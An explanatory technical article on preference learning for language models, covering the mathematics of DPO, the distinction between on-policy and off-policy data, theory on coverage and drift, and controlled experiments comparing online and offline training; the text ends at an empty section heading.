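# On-policy data and model-generated feedback in preference learning for language models

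## Preference learning and the meaning of on-policy data

Preference learning is a family of methods for training a language model on comparisons between responses. Someone reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one, and training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Developers apply it late, after the model has learned from large text collections and then from imitating examples of good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. It suits qualities such as clarity or tact, which nobody knows how to write as a formula. Lambert explains the intuition in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writing that it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

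It is less clear where the two responses should come from and who should compare them. Many training runs reuse fixed collections of text written by other models. In an alternative approach, the model being trained writes both responses, and either it or another model judges them. Lambert writes that preference data from a closely related model make training more robust, but concedes that the need for such data is "not well documented". Evaluating this claim requires examining how a single comparison changes a model.

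### From a comparison to a training signal

In this section, x is a prompt, y is a response, and π(y|x) is the probability of y given x under the model being trained. That model is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so π(y|x) is a product of many small probabilities, and its logarithm is easier to work with.

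To turn comparisons into numbers, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for contests between pairs. Every response has a hidden score r(x, y), its reward, and the probability that y₁ beats y₂ is

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give even odds. A lead of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes nothing. The assumption is a strong one: if annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) does without it and works with a full table of pairwise probabilities.

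The older training route has two stages. Developers first fit a reward model, a network that outputs one number per response, by minimising −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over pairs in which y⁺ is the chosen response and y⁻ the rejected one. They then use reinforcement learning to adjust the policy so as to

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here E is the average over prompts and over responses sampled from the policy. The reference policy π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has drifted from π_ref, as the average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over the policy's own responses, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes that drift. Without the penalty, the policy could move into kinds of text where the reward model's scores are unreliable, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

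Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to one. It runs over every possible response, which makes it too expensive to estimate in practice. Solving the equation for the reward, however, gives r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x), and the Z(x) term is the same for both responses in a pair. It cancels from the Bradley-Terry difference. What remains is a loss that needs only the probabilities under the policy and the reference:

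L_DPO = −log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)] ).

Training minimises the average of this loss over the pairs in the dataset.

### One update worked through

Suppose β = 0.1 and, partway through training, the log-ratio to the reference is −2 for the chosen response and −5 for the rejected one. The margin, which is the quantity inside σ, is 0.1 × (−2 − (−5)) = 0.3, so the loss is −log σ(0.3), about 0.55. At the start of training, when the policy and reference are identical, the margin is 0 and the loss is about 0.69, so the policy has made some progress on this pair.

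The gradient, which gives the direction and size of the parameter change, is

−β · σ(−margin) · [∇ log π(y⁺|x) − ∇ log π(y⁻|x)].

A gradient descent step pushes the probability of the chosen text up and that of the rejected text down. At a margin of 0.3, the step is weighted by σ(−0.3), about 0.43. The weight starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the policy learns to rank the pair correctly; at a margin of 3 it would be below 0.05. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weight can make a model degenerate.

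Both log-ratios are negative. The policy now gives the chosen response about 14% of the probability that the reference gave it, and the rejected response less than 1%. The loss has still gone down because it depends only on the gap between the log-ratios. Probabilities sum to one, so the missing probability has gone to other responses, but neither the loss nor its gradient has a term for them. Their probabilities still change because all responses depend on the same parameters, but nobody has compared these responses, so the change isn't based on any preference label for them.

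This matters little if the pair resembles what the policy writes. If another model wrote both texts, the policy may almost never produce either, and the update corrects a ranking between two responses that users would rarely see. To check how large the mismatch can be, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, measured the log-probability under GPT-2 Large of its own summaries and of summaries generated by PaLM 2-S. The PaLM summaries had clearly lower probability, whether or not the GPT-2 summaries were the preferred ones. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and PaLM 2 from 2023, so the gap between two models of the same generation is probably smaller.

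When the model that generated a dataset is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses to bring the starting policy closer to the data. This reduces only the initial mismatch because, as Guo and colleagues observe, the policy keeps changing during training while the dataset stays fixed.

Reinforcement learning with a reward model avoids this difficulty because its objective averages over responses from the policy itself. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, point out that the methods all aim at the same optimal policy and would reach it with complete data and infinite computation. In practice the data have gaps, and the main quantity in the theory is how well the data cover the responses that matter.

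### Who writes, who labels, and when

Researchers setting up a training run must decide who or what writes the responses, who or what labels them, and whether to add new data during training. Papers often use one word for all three choices. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) separates writing responses from evaluating them, and treats how judgements are converted into scores, pairs or rankings as a further design choice.

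Whether a response is on-policy depends on who or what wrote it. Guo and colleagues use the term strictly, requiring both responses in a pair to come from the policy as it stands at that training step. By this standard, even samples from the starting model are off-policy after the first update. Common practice is looser. Tajwar and colleagues note that proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm for this task, can take several updates on one sampled response, with a safeguard against responses whose probability has changed too much since they were sampled. Lambert describes a still looser usage, in which data from the current family of models count as on-policy. A sensible compromise is to count responses from the current policy, or a very recent version of it, as on-policy, and text by people, other models or a much earlier version as off-policy.

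Online training collects new responses or labels as it proceeds, while offline training uses a fixed dataset. Guo and colleagues include on-policy sampling in their definition of "online", but online training can also use off-policy data, so *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) divides online methods into on-policy and off-policy ones. For example, an online run that mixes in old data is partly off-policy. A fixed dataset that the policy wrote just before training is offline, but it is close to on-policy when training begins.

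Methods can be more or less online, depending on how much data they collect between updates. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) distinguishes updating after every pair from updating after a large batch, and uses "iterative" only for the batch version. In a footnote to *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) call such batch methods only "partially online", then adopt "on-policy" as shorthand for the whole approach.

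Neither pair of terms specifies what provides the labels. Labels can come from a person, a reward model, a prompted language model (a judge), the policy itself, or an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. The main methods are classified as follows.

| Method | Who writes the responses | Who labels them | When new data arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO, as first described | The reference policy | People | Never |
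| Standard DPO on a public dataset | Usually other models | The dataset's annotators, human or AI | Never |
| Iterative DPO | The policy at the start of each round | Usually a reward model | Once per round |
| Online DPO with a judge | The current policy | A prompted language model | At every step |
| Reinforcement learning with a reward model | The current policy | A reward model fitted earlier to comparisons | At every sampling step, though the reward model usually stays fixed |

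In the last row, the responses are fresh, but the scores come from a model trained on an older dataset, so Tajwar and colleagues classify the method as a form of offline learning with a learned reward model. Guo and colleagues make the same point about iterative DPO, where the reward model has to score unfamiliar text as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data. They present a prompted judge as the solution. This is only partly convincing, because the judge is also a fixed model that hasn't been trained on this policy's output. Its advantage is breadth, and whether that is enough depends on how accurate the judge is.

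Comparisons between methods often change several of these choices at once. Moving from standard to iterative DPO adds fresh responses and usually a separate preference model. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) found that iterative DPO consistently performed better across model sizes. It also found that, under the same optimisation settings, an explicit preference model matched the true preference probabilities more closely than the implicit one in a DPO policy. Part of the advantage that papers credit to on-policy sampling may therefore come from the preference model that labels the responses.

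Better designs vary the source of the responses and hold the other choices constant. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) relabelled off-policy responses from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, with PairRM, the ranking model it used as ground truth throughout, so that differences between datasets could not come from different labelling criteria. *CroCo* (2026) trained one model, EuroLLM-9B, on responses from another, aya-3B, and kept the rest of the procedure the same.

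### The training loop

With these choices in view, most on-policy methods reduce to the same short loop:

1. Draw a batch of prompts.
2. Sample two or more responses to each prompt from the current policy.
3. Have the labeller mark a chosen and a rejected response.
4. Update the policy on the new pairs, with the DPO loss or a similar one, and return to step 1.

Methods differ widely in how long they keep the policy fixed between samplings. Guo and colleagues sampled new responses at every training step, in batches of 128 prompts. *MaPPO* (2025) describes a faster, iterative version that divides the prompts into K equal subsets. In each round, the developers freeze the policy, generate two responses for every prompt in one subset, score them with a reward model, and train on the resulting pairs before moving to the next subset. By the end of a round, the policy is training on text from a slightly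 older version of itself. Iterative sampling is faster because a frozen model can generate all its responses in parallel.

The two responses in a comparison can come from different sources. *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data* (2026) formally defines online DPO with two sampling policies in each round, one per response, which may differ. Exploration methods use this to compare responses from the current policy with responses from one that explores more.

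In step 4, the policy's parameters now affect both which texts appear in the pair and the loss on that pair, so an exact gradient would have to account for the sampling. Guo and colleagues ignore this dependence and treat the sampled, labelled pair as fixed data.

The reference policy may also change between rounds. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) describes variants that use the latest policy as the reference for each new round. The KL penalty then limits drift within each round but does not directly limit total drift. Kim and colleagues analyse an algorithm that keeps the original reference in its loss throughout. Papers that report "iterative DPO" can differ on this point, which matters for any claim about how far a model can safely move from its starting behaviour.

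### Responses, labels and critiques

The term "AI feedback" covers three kinds of model output. A response is candidate text, and whether it is on-policy depends on which model wrote it. A preference label marks which of two responses is better or gives each a score. A written critique describes what is wrong with a response and may suggest how to fix it.

A binary preference label conveys at most one bit of information about two responses that may each run to hundreds of words. The label is also only relative. Lambert stresses that the chosen answer need not be correct, since both responses may be wrong and the label then marks the less bad one. Guo and colleagues used a large model as the judge. They prompted it with both responses, read off the probabilities it gave to answering "1" or "2", and averaged the result over both orders of presentation, since such models tend to favour a response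 because of its position. The policy received no explanation of the judge's preference.

A critique can convey much more, but it is more complicated to collect and needs an extra step before it can be used for training. Usually a model reads the critique and writes a refinement, a new version of the response. Song cites Constitutional AI, a 2022 method in which a model criticises and revises text according to written principles.

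Refined responses are harder to classify as on-policy or off-policy. If the judge rewrites the response, the new text is off-policy. If the policy rewrites its own response with the critique in its prompt, the policy generates the new text, but it might never have produced that text from the original prompt alone. A strict definition would exclude such text from on-policy data, although it is likely to be much closer to the policy's usual outputs than another model's answer would be.

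### What robustness can mean

Claims that on-policy training is "more robust" refer to at least five properties, which call for different tests.

Resistance to overoptimization matters because a policy trained for a long time against an imperfect signal can keep raising its measured reward while its responses get worse. Detecting this requires a gold reward, which is a scoring rule or model that the experimenter treats as the truth and keeps out of training. A falling win rate is weaker evidence. In one run by Guo and colleagues, offline DPO improved on its starting model until about step 3,500 and then dropped sharply, as scored by an outside judge. Fresh responses do not remove the danger by themselves, and Kim and colleagues warn that repeated training on a single AI annotator's signals can lead to overfitting or degeneracy.

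Another property is resistance to harmful requests, including jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a request or otherwise get around a model's training to refuse it. The natural measure is how often the model complies with harmful requests. A fair test also counts how often it refuses harmless ones, because a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

Forgetting is the loss of abilities that the model had before preference training. It can occur when the preference data don't cover those abilities. Forgetting and poor results on the new task can each occur without the other, so measuring only the gain on that task doesn't show whether the model has forgotten anything. In the *CroCo* experiment with another model's responses, DPO improved on the baseline by at most 1.7 points and often left scores flat or slightly lower, but it caused no catastrophic forgetting.

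A method is robust to label errors if wrong comparisons do little damage. Some errors are random, and others follow a pattern, such as the preferences Song lists among AI judges for longer responses, for the first response shown and for text from their own model family. The DPO update does not protect against these errors. Swapping the labels in the worked example changes the margin to −0.3, raises the loss to about 0.85 and raises the gradient weight from 0.43 to 0.57. The gradient gives the most weight to pairs where the policy disagrees with the label, whether the policy or the labeller is wrong.

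Finally, preferences can differ between people or change over time. The annotators behind a dataset may not resemble the eventual users, and a developer may revise the rules a model should follow. A policy can therefore fail its users even if the labels accurately record what someone wanted. Using one reward for everyone also tends to favour the majority. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes variants of DPO that minimise the loss for the worst-served group instead of the average loss.

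## What theory proves about sampling from the current model

On-policy methods often beat offline ones in practice, but it is surprisingly hard to explain why. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) describes the puzzle for two-stage training, in which a reward model fitted to a fixed set of human comparisons scores new responses from the policy. These scores depend on human preferences only through the original comparisons. The data processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, implies that processing a dataset cannot add information about its source. The newly scored responses therefore contain no new information about what people prefer, and fitting the reward model may lose some of what the comparisons contained.

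Swamy and colleagues also prove that, under ideal conditions, fitting a reward model and then running reinforcement learning on it gives the same policy as applying DPO to the original comparisons. The proof assumes that the reward model can represent exactly the implicit rewards of DPO policies, β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], that the network can represent the best-fitting policy, and that optimisation is exact at every stage. The result holds for any number of comparisons, however badly they cover the possible responses.

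Their experiments gave a different result. They trained Pythia models, a series of small open models from 2023, to summarise online posts, using DPO with the same settings offline and online. The offline arm trained on the human comparisons. For the online arm, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with a reward model fitted to those same comparisons, and kept the top and bottom summaries as a pair. The online results did clearly better in comparisons judged by GPT-4o. A further online round also improved the policy that offline DPO had produced, without any new human labels.

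### Rival explanations

Some researchers concluded from ablations in 2024 that on-policy samples are simply more useful to learn from. Swamy and colleagues object that this doesn't identify a mechanism, because given the reward model, one could in principle compute the optimal policy without sampling from any policy.

DPO may also fail to keep the policy near the reference. That can't explain the whole gap in these experiments, because both arms used the same form of regularisation. Earlier attempts to add an explicit KL penalty to DPO narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

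Extra samples might make a good policy easier to find, even if the existing data already determine what that policy is. Swamy and colleagues tested this by generating and labelling responses to additional prompts, which nearly tripled the training data but barely changed the win rate.

The human comparisons covered summaries from many models, and reward models might benefit more than policies from such varied data. The team therefore built a narrow dataset by sampling only from the supervised model and having GPT-4o choose the winners. With this dataset, an online round that started from the supervised model now only matched offline DPO, but one that started from the offline DPO policy still improved that policy.

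The evidence favoured the remaining suggestion, that reward models generalise better to unfamiliar responses. A separate reward model, which gives one score to a whole response, predicted held-out preferences better than a reward built from the policy's token probabilities, and including DPO's reference policy in that reward made its predictions even worse. The three rewards ranked in the same order in best-of-N tests, which generate N responses and keep the one with the highest reward. But both kinds of reward started from the same network and used the same data, so the difference in their accuracy also needs explaining.

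### When judging is easier than generating

Swamy and colleagues favour an explanation based on a generation-verification gap, which exists when checking an answer takes a simpler procedure than producing one. They assume that neural networks, even large ones, can learn simple functions from fewer examples. A reward model may then learn a fairly simple scoring rule from limited comparisons. Reinforcement learning searches only the policies that are optimal for simple scoring rules, whereas DPO searches all policies. On this account, on-policy sampling helps because it is a practical way to turn a scoring rule into a policy, even though it adds no information about preferences.

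This hypothesis predicts that the online advantage should disappear when generating a summary is no harder than judging one. Swamy and colleagues tried to create this condition in two ways. They first limited summaries to two words, and an online round improved the win rate by at most about one percentage point. They then replaced human judgement with ROUGE-L, which counts how many words of a human-written reference summary appear in the same order in the model's summary. A reward model has to encode the reference summaries to compute this score, and a model that encodes them can also generate them. The online round gave no improvement. A second epoch of offline training still raised the score slightly, so the policy had not already reached the highest possible score.

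Reward models much smaller than the policy gave nearly the same best-of-N results as reward models of equal size, which further suggests that judging summaries is easier than writing them. The hypothesis also predicts that the gap will vanish with unlimited data. Swamy and colleagues instead found a gap of 10 to 12 points at every dataset size they tried. They infer that summarisation needs far more comparisons than the full dataset contains, which is possible, though the experiment doesn't confirm it.

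Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, agree that the reward implicit in a DPO policy often ranks responses less accurately than a separate reward model, but they dispute that this is because the policy must also generate good answers. They prove that a policy can learn to rank every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin δ while raising its total probability of answering correctly by no more than a factor of exp(δ/β). If δ equals β, a model that was initially right once in a billion attempts could learn to rank answers perfectly and still be right fewer than three times in a billion.

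They tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips through a network that visit every point exactly once. These routes are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. A Pythia-1B model with an implicit reward picked the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model, but it generated no valid routes.

Razin and colleagues attribute the usual accuracy gap between separate and implicit reward models to the implicit models' sensitivity to wording. They show analytically that increasing the implicit reward of one response can lower that of a paraphrase. In one experiment, they trained models to prefer four expressions of agreement over four of disagreement, then paraphrased all eight. The separate reward models ranked every paraphrased pair correctly, while the implicit ones ranked only about 2% correctly. In tests with six models of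 1 to 8 billion parameters, separate reward models also did better on paraphrased and translated responses, but had no such advantage on new subject areas.

The proof is about what a policy can represent, whereas Swamy and colleagues' hypothesis is about how many comparisons a policy needs in order to learn. The Hamiltonian experiment challenges that hypothesis more directly, though it covers only one artificial task. Sensitivity to wording may even explain the ROUGE-L result, because ROUGE-L rewards exact words, which makes a reward that is sensitive to them less of a disadvantage. The existing experiments don't clearly distinguish between the two explanations.

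### Coverage and drift

Another line of theory starts with the responses missing from the data. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) compare online reinforcement learning with offline contrastive methods such as DPO, which train directly on the contrast between chosen and rejected responses in a fixed dataset. They assume that the reference policy generated the data, and measure coverage by the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). A large ratio means that the policy often gives a response that the data rarely contain.

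Global coverage requires this ratio to stay below some constant C for every possible policy, prompt and response. For any given response, some policy puts all its probability on it, so C must be at least 1 divided by the smallest probability the reference gives any response. For language models, that makes C enormous. If the reference gives each token of a 100-token response a probability of one half, the response has a probability of about 1 in 10³⁰, so C must be at least about 10³⁰.

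Local coverage, or coverage within a KL ball, requires the bound only for policies whose KL divergence from the reference is below a chosen limit. Its constant is never larger than the global coverage constant and may be much smaller.

Song and colleagues assume that the learned reward is accurate on average over the reference policy's responses, with mean squared error ε. They prove that DPO then falls short of the best achievable objective by at most order C√ε, where C is the global coverage constant. If global coverage fails, some policy can satisfy the accuracy condition and still have an objective of minus infinity. They prove a similar failure for IPO, another offline contrastive method. For online reinforcement learning with a bounded reward model, the same kind of bound holds with the local coverage constant in place of the global one.

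The difference arises because DPO measures drift only on responses in the dataset, whereas the penalty in reinforcement learning covers the responses the current policy is likely to produce.

### An example with three responses

In a simple example, a prompt has only three possible responses. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.4995, 0.4995 and 0.001, and the data contain only the first two. A dataset of 300 pairs sampled from this reference would miss the third response more than half the time. If annotators prefer the first response to the second two times out of three, and β = 1, the average DPO loss is lowest for any policy that makes the first response twice as likely as the second.

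| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the first response | 2/3 | 0.02 |
| Probability of the second response | 1/3 | 0.01 |
| Probability of the third response | 0 | 0.97 |
| Average DPO loss | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| KL divergence from the reference | about 0.06 nats | about 6.6 nats |
| Largest ratio to the reference | 1.3 | 970 |

Both policies minimise the loss, but 97% of the time policy B gives the third response, which nobody has judged. If that response is as good as the second, and the second has a reward of 0, policy A scores about 0.40 on the KL-penalised objective and policy B about −6.6. Policy B scores higher only if the third response's reward exceeds the second's by more than about 7.2, enough to win more than 99.9% of comparisons between the two. Each tenfold reduction in the third response's probability under the reference adds about 2.2 nats (units of information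 based on natural logarithms) to policy B's divergence, which lowers its score further. At zero probability the divergence is infinite, as in the proof by Song and colleagues.

A single sample from policy B will usually reveal the problem, even without a label. The third response has a log-ratio of ln(0.97/0.001), or about 6.9, so a KL estimate from the policy's own responses is immediately high. This resolves part of the information puzzle, because on-policy samples can show how far the policy has drifted even if they provide no new information about human preferences.

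The example shows that the loss permits policy B, but training may never reach it. If each response has its own independent parameter, ordinary gradient descent from the reference raises the first parameter and lowers the second by the same amount, ending near (0.666, 0.333, 0.0009), close to policy A. In a language model, responses share parameters, so training can move probability elsewhere. The 2024 paper *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* had already used a synthetic example to argue that DPO is more susceptible than PPO to responses outside the data. Song and colleagues note that an earlier construction of this kind assumed arbitrarily large reward errors. Their proof shows that a bad solution remains possible even when the reward is accurate on average.

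Sharing parameters can also help. Song and colleagues simulated 100 responses described by 16 features and trained DPO on comparisons among only 50 of them. The best response was not among the 50, but DPO correctly raised its probability while lowering that of the preferred responses in the data. In a second simulation, with 500 unrelated responses and data on half of them, the average probability of the unseen responses rose even though the data contained no evidence about their quality. A fall in the probability of chosen responses is therefore not harmful in itself, but it is harmful when the features don't indicate where the probability should go.

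The weak point of the positive result for reinforcement learning is its assumption of bounded rewards. If the reward model's scores lie between −R′ and R′, Song and colleagues prove that the trained policy's KL divergence is at most 2R′/β. With R′ = 1 and β = 1, the limit is 2 nats, which rules out policy B. With β = 0.1, the limit is 20 nats, which rules out no policy in the example because none can exceed 6.9. Kim and colleagues give 0.01 to 0.1 as the typical range for β. Song and colleagues also warn that a policy with limited KL divergence can still have an exponentially large ratio to the reference on particular responses, so even the local constant may be large.

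### HyPO

Song and colleagues used this theory to design Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO). At each step, HyPO computes the DPO loss on a batch of offline pairs. It also samples responses from the current policy, uses them to estimate the KL divergence, and adds that estimate to the loss as a penalty. The sampled responses need no labels, and HyPO needs no separate reward model.

The first experiment trained Pythia models to summarise posts, with GPT-4 as judge. The second trained the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback and tested the model on two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench. The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled win rates, which adjust for judges' preference for long answers.

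| Model and measure | DPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B, win rate | 42.2% | 46.4% |
| Pythia 1.4B, KL divergence | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B, win rate | 44.4% | 50.5% |
| Pythia 2.8B, KL divergence | 69.0 | 49.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, AlpacaEval 2.0 (26.0% before training) | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MT-Bench out of 10 (8.10 before training) | 7.75 | 8.09 |

HyPO improved on DPO in every row, and on MT-Bench it avoided most of the drop in score that DPO caused. When Song and colleagues extended the summarisation training to five epochs, HyPO also drifted less from the reference model. Its on-policy responses carried no preference information, so these gains are good evidence that controlling drift helps by itself. But HyPO's win rate on summarisation was still lower than those published for PPO. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their theory may not capture every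 benefit of online training, and suggest that a separate reward model may generalise better. Swamy and colleagues later found this difference in generalisation.

### How each round improves the next

In the information puzzle, every label comes from the original comparisons. Kim and colleagues (ICML 2026) instead analyse a setting in which a preference source labels new responses in every round. Each label then adds information, and how much depends on which responses the source compares.

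Their main result concerns policies of the form π_θ(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) exp(θ·φ(x, y)). Here π₀ is the starting policy, φ(x, y) is a list of d numerical features of a response, and θ is the list of weights that training adjusts. The target policy has weights θ*. Coverage in this setting depends on features as well as individual responses. A policy covers the target well if its responses vary in all the ways the target's do. Let C(r) be the worst coverage constant among policies whose weights lie within distance r of θ*, and let R be a bound on the distance between the starting policy's weights and θ*.

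After a round with n comparisons, the squared error is at most proportional to C(r)/n, where r was the error before that round. A more accurate policy generates more informative comparisons, which make the next policy more accurate. Kim and colleagues call this the coverage improvement principle.

A simplified calculation shows how quickly sampling from the current model can reduce error. It uses C(r) = e^(2r), a general upper bound, starts with an error bound of r = 3, and sets the batch size so that the new squared error is 0.002 × C(r). The error bound falls from 3 to 0.90, then to 0.11, 0.050 and 0.047. If the starting policy generates all four batches instead, the bound after the same number of comparisons is 0.45. Most of the gain comes in the first two rounds, after which the batch size limits further progress.

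The corresponding lower bound applies to every possible offline learner, including DPO. If all comparisons come from the starting policy, Kim and colleagues prove that reaching an error of ε requires a number of comparisons of order C(R)/ε² in the worst case. On-policy DPO needs a total of order

max(R²/ε², C(R) ln(R/ε)).

The coverage constant multiplies 1/ε² in the offline requirement but only a logarithm in the on-policy requirement. If C(R) = 10,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, then, ignoring other constants and smaller logarithmic factors, the offline requirement is 1,000,000 comparisons and the on-policy requirement is about 39,000.

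On-policy sampling doesn't reduce the data needed in the first batch, which comes from the starting policy just as offline data does. Kim and colleagues require that batch to be at least of order C(R). If the batches in the simplified calculation were twelve times smaller, the first error bound would be 3.1, no better than the starting value, and the argument would fail. The full theorem requires even larger batches. With ten features and a target of halving the error in each round, its explicit constants multiply C(R) by more than a million to give the number of comparisons per round. Such constants are usually far larger than practice requires, so the theorem is better evidence for the mechanism than for any particular batch size.

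The theorem also assumes that preference labels follow the true Bradley-Terry probabilities. If a judge has a consistent bias, on-policy DPO converges to the judge's preferences, so faster convergence does not help the user. The target must also be realizable, meaning that some choice of weights reproduces it exactly. Kim and colleagues say that their results otherwise include an additional error term. The lower bound describes the hardest cases, in which the starting policy rarely generates the responses that matter. A starting policy with good coverage leaves much less room for improvement.

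Kim and colleagues tested the prediction on real language models. They trained Pythia-1.4B to summarise posts over five rounds, with a larger Pythia reward model providing labels. On-policy DPO improved quickly, whereas training for five epochs on the first round's data helped early on, then stagnated and declined somewhat. On AlpacaEval 2.0, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached length-controlled win rates of 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% after successive on-policy rounds, compared with 41.3% after three epochs of off-policy DPO. On-policy training was behind after one round and ahead after two, as one would expect if the advantage builds up through better data. These runs used fixed reward models as the preference source, so they don't test what happens when the source is exact.

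### Rewards in place of binary labels

In reward distillation, the policy learns to match the difference between the rewards a reward model assigns to two responses, instead of learning from a binary choice between them. This removes the randomness of binary labels. Kim and colleagues prove that the error can then fall in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n, until it reaches a floor set by the reward model's error.

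Their analysis also addresses whether the reference policy should change between rounds. REBEL, an existing distillation method, uses the previous round's policy as its reference and applies the full reward again each time. If one round should make a response twice as likely as another, five rounds make it 32 times as likely. With enough rounds, the policy gives only the highest-reward response. In the experiments with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, REBEL's length-controlled win rate peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. A version that subtracted the reward already learned rose to 44.1% in the fifth round. These differences are small but in the predicted direction.

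### A designed sampler that needs two rounds

Purely on-policy sampling still depends on the starting policy's coverage. To remove this dependence, Kim and colleagues propose drawing half of the data from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution chosen before training. They build the fixed distribution with G-optimal design, a statistical method for choosing measurements to minimize the largest uncertainty in any prediction. In the three-response example, if the responses have nothing in common, the design gives each a probability of one third. A pair drawn from it compares the third response with one of the others 44% of the time, versus 0.2% for a pair drawn from the reference.

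In the first round, the designed half makes the estimated weights reasonably accurate for every kind of response, including those the starting policy rarely generates, so the resulting policy covers the target well. In the second round, the half drawn from this policy improves accuracy on the responses the target policy would give. Kim and colleagues prove that two rounds suffice. The batch size no longer includes the coverage constant and is of order dR²/ε² up to logarithmic factors, where d is again the number of features.

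This result uses the same linear policies and exact preference source as the analysis of on-policy DPO, and it requires the developer to know the features in advance. The developer must also compute a separate design for every prompt, over all its possible responses. That is feasible for a short list of candidates but not for all the text a language model could write. Kim and colleagues leave open whether additional structure in the features could make a separate computation for every prompt unnecessary.

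## Controlled experiments on why on-policy sampling helps

Experiments can test whether a mechanism that is possible in theory matters when a network is trained for a few thousand steps. Most of the controlled evidence comes from two studies published in 2024. Tajwar and colleagues separately varied the age of the samples, the number of updates per sample and the loss function, on tasks ranging from toy problems to real preference data. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, measured a gap between online and offline training and tested five possible explanations for it. In the main language experiments of both studies, the online labels come from a model fitted to the same comparisons that the offline methods use, so the information puzzle applies to them.

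### Fresh and stale samples

Tajwar and colleagues began with a bandit problem, a simple reinforcement learning task in which the learner gives one response to a prompt and immediately receives a reward. Each response was a string of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100, and the policy was a tiny transformer with 0.9 million parameters. A token earned more reward the closer its number was to a chosen peak, and a response's reward was the average over its tokens. The learner received the true reward, so labelling errors could not affect the results.

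The reference policy favoured tokens around number 15. One reward function peaked at token 20, close to what the policy already produced, and the other peaked at token 70. Token 70 is about nine times rarer than token 15 under the distribution behind the reference policy. If the ten tokens in a response are independent, a response of all 70s is more than a billion times rarer than one of all 15s.

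The policy learned by best-of-N training, which samples several responses and imitates the one with the highest reward. To control how on-policy the training was, the team kept the size of each update's mini-batch fixed and varied how many responses the policy generated at a time. A large batch lasts for several updates, so the later updates use stale responses from a slightly older policy. With the same total amount of data, smaller, more frequent batches gave better results for both reward functions. Stale data slowed learning severely when the reward peak was at token 70, but much less when it was at token 20.

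The next experiments used language models and rewards based on response length. The true reward was still known, but the policy trained against a reward model fitted to preference pairs, as it would in practice.

| Task | Preferred response | Good responses under the reference policy | Effect of fresher samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min Length | The shorter one | Rare | Faster learning and shorter responses |
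| Mode Length | The one closer to the average length of 203 | Common | Little difference, with some unstable runs |
| Skew Length | The shorter one, in a dataset where 95% of responses were cut short | Rare, and the dataset looks unlike the reference policy's output | Faster learning, with larger gaps in measured reward than in Min Length |

These results came from PPO, but REINFORCE and reward-weighted regression (RWR) showed the same general pattern. REINFORCE is a simpler relative of PPO that makes one update per sample. RWR imitates every sampled response, giving more weight to those with higher rewards. The PPO runs used mini-batches of 64 responses and batches of 64 to 256, so even in the largest batches, the responses came from a policy at most three updates old. That was enough to slow learning in Min Length.

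On AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of simulated human preferences, larger batches again led to lower gold reward for both RWR and REINFORCE. The policy was Pythia-1.4B, and a gold reward model labelled pairs of its responses to create the preference data. These experiments all compare fresh and slightly stale samples from one policy, so they are only indirect evidence about training on another model's responses.

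### Using each sample more than once

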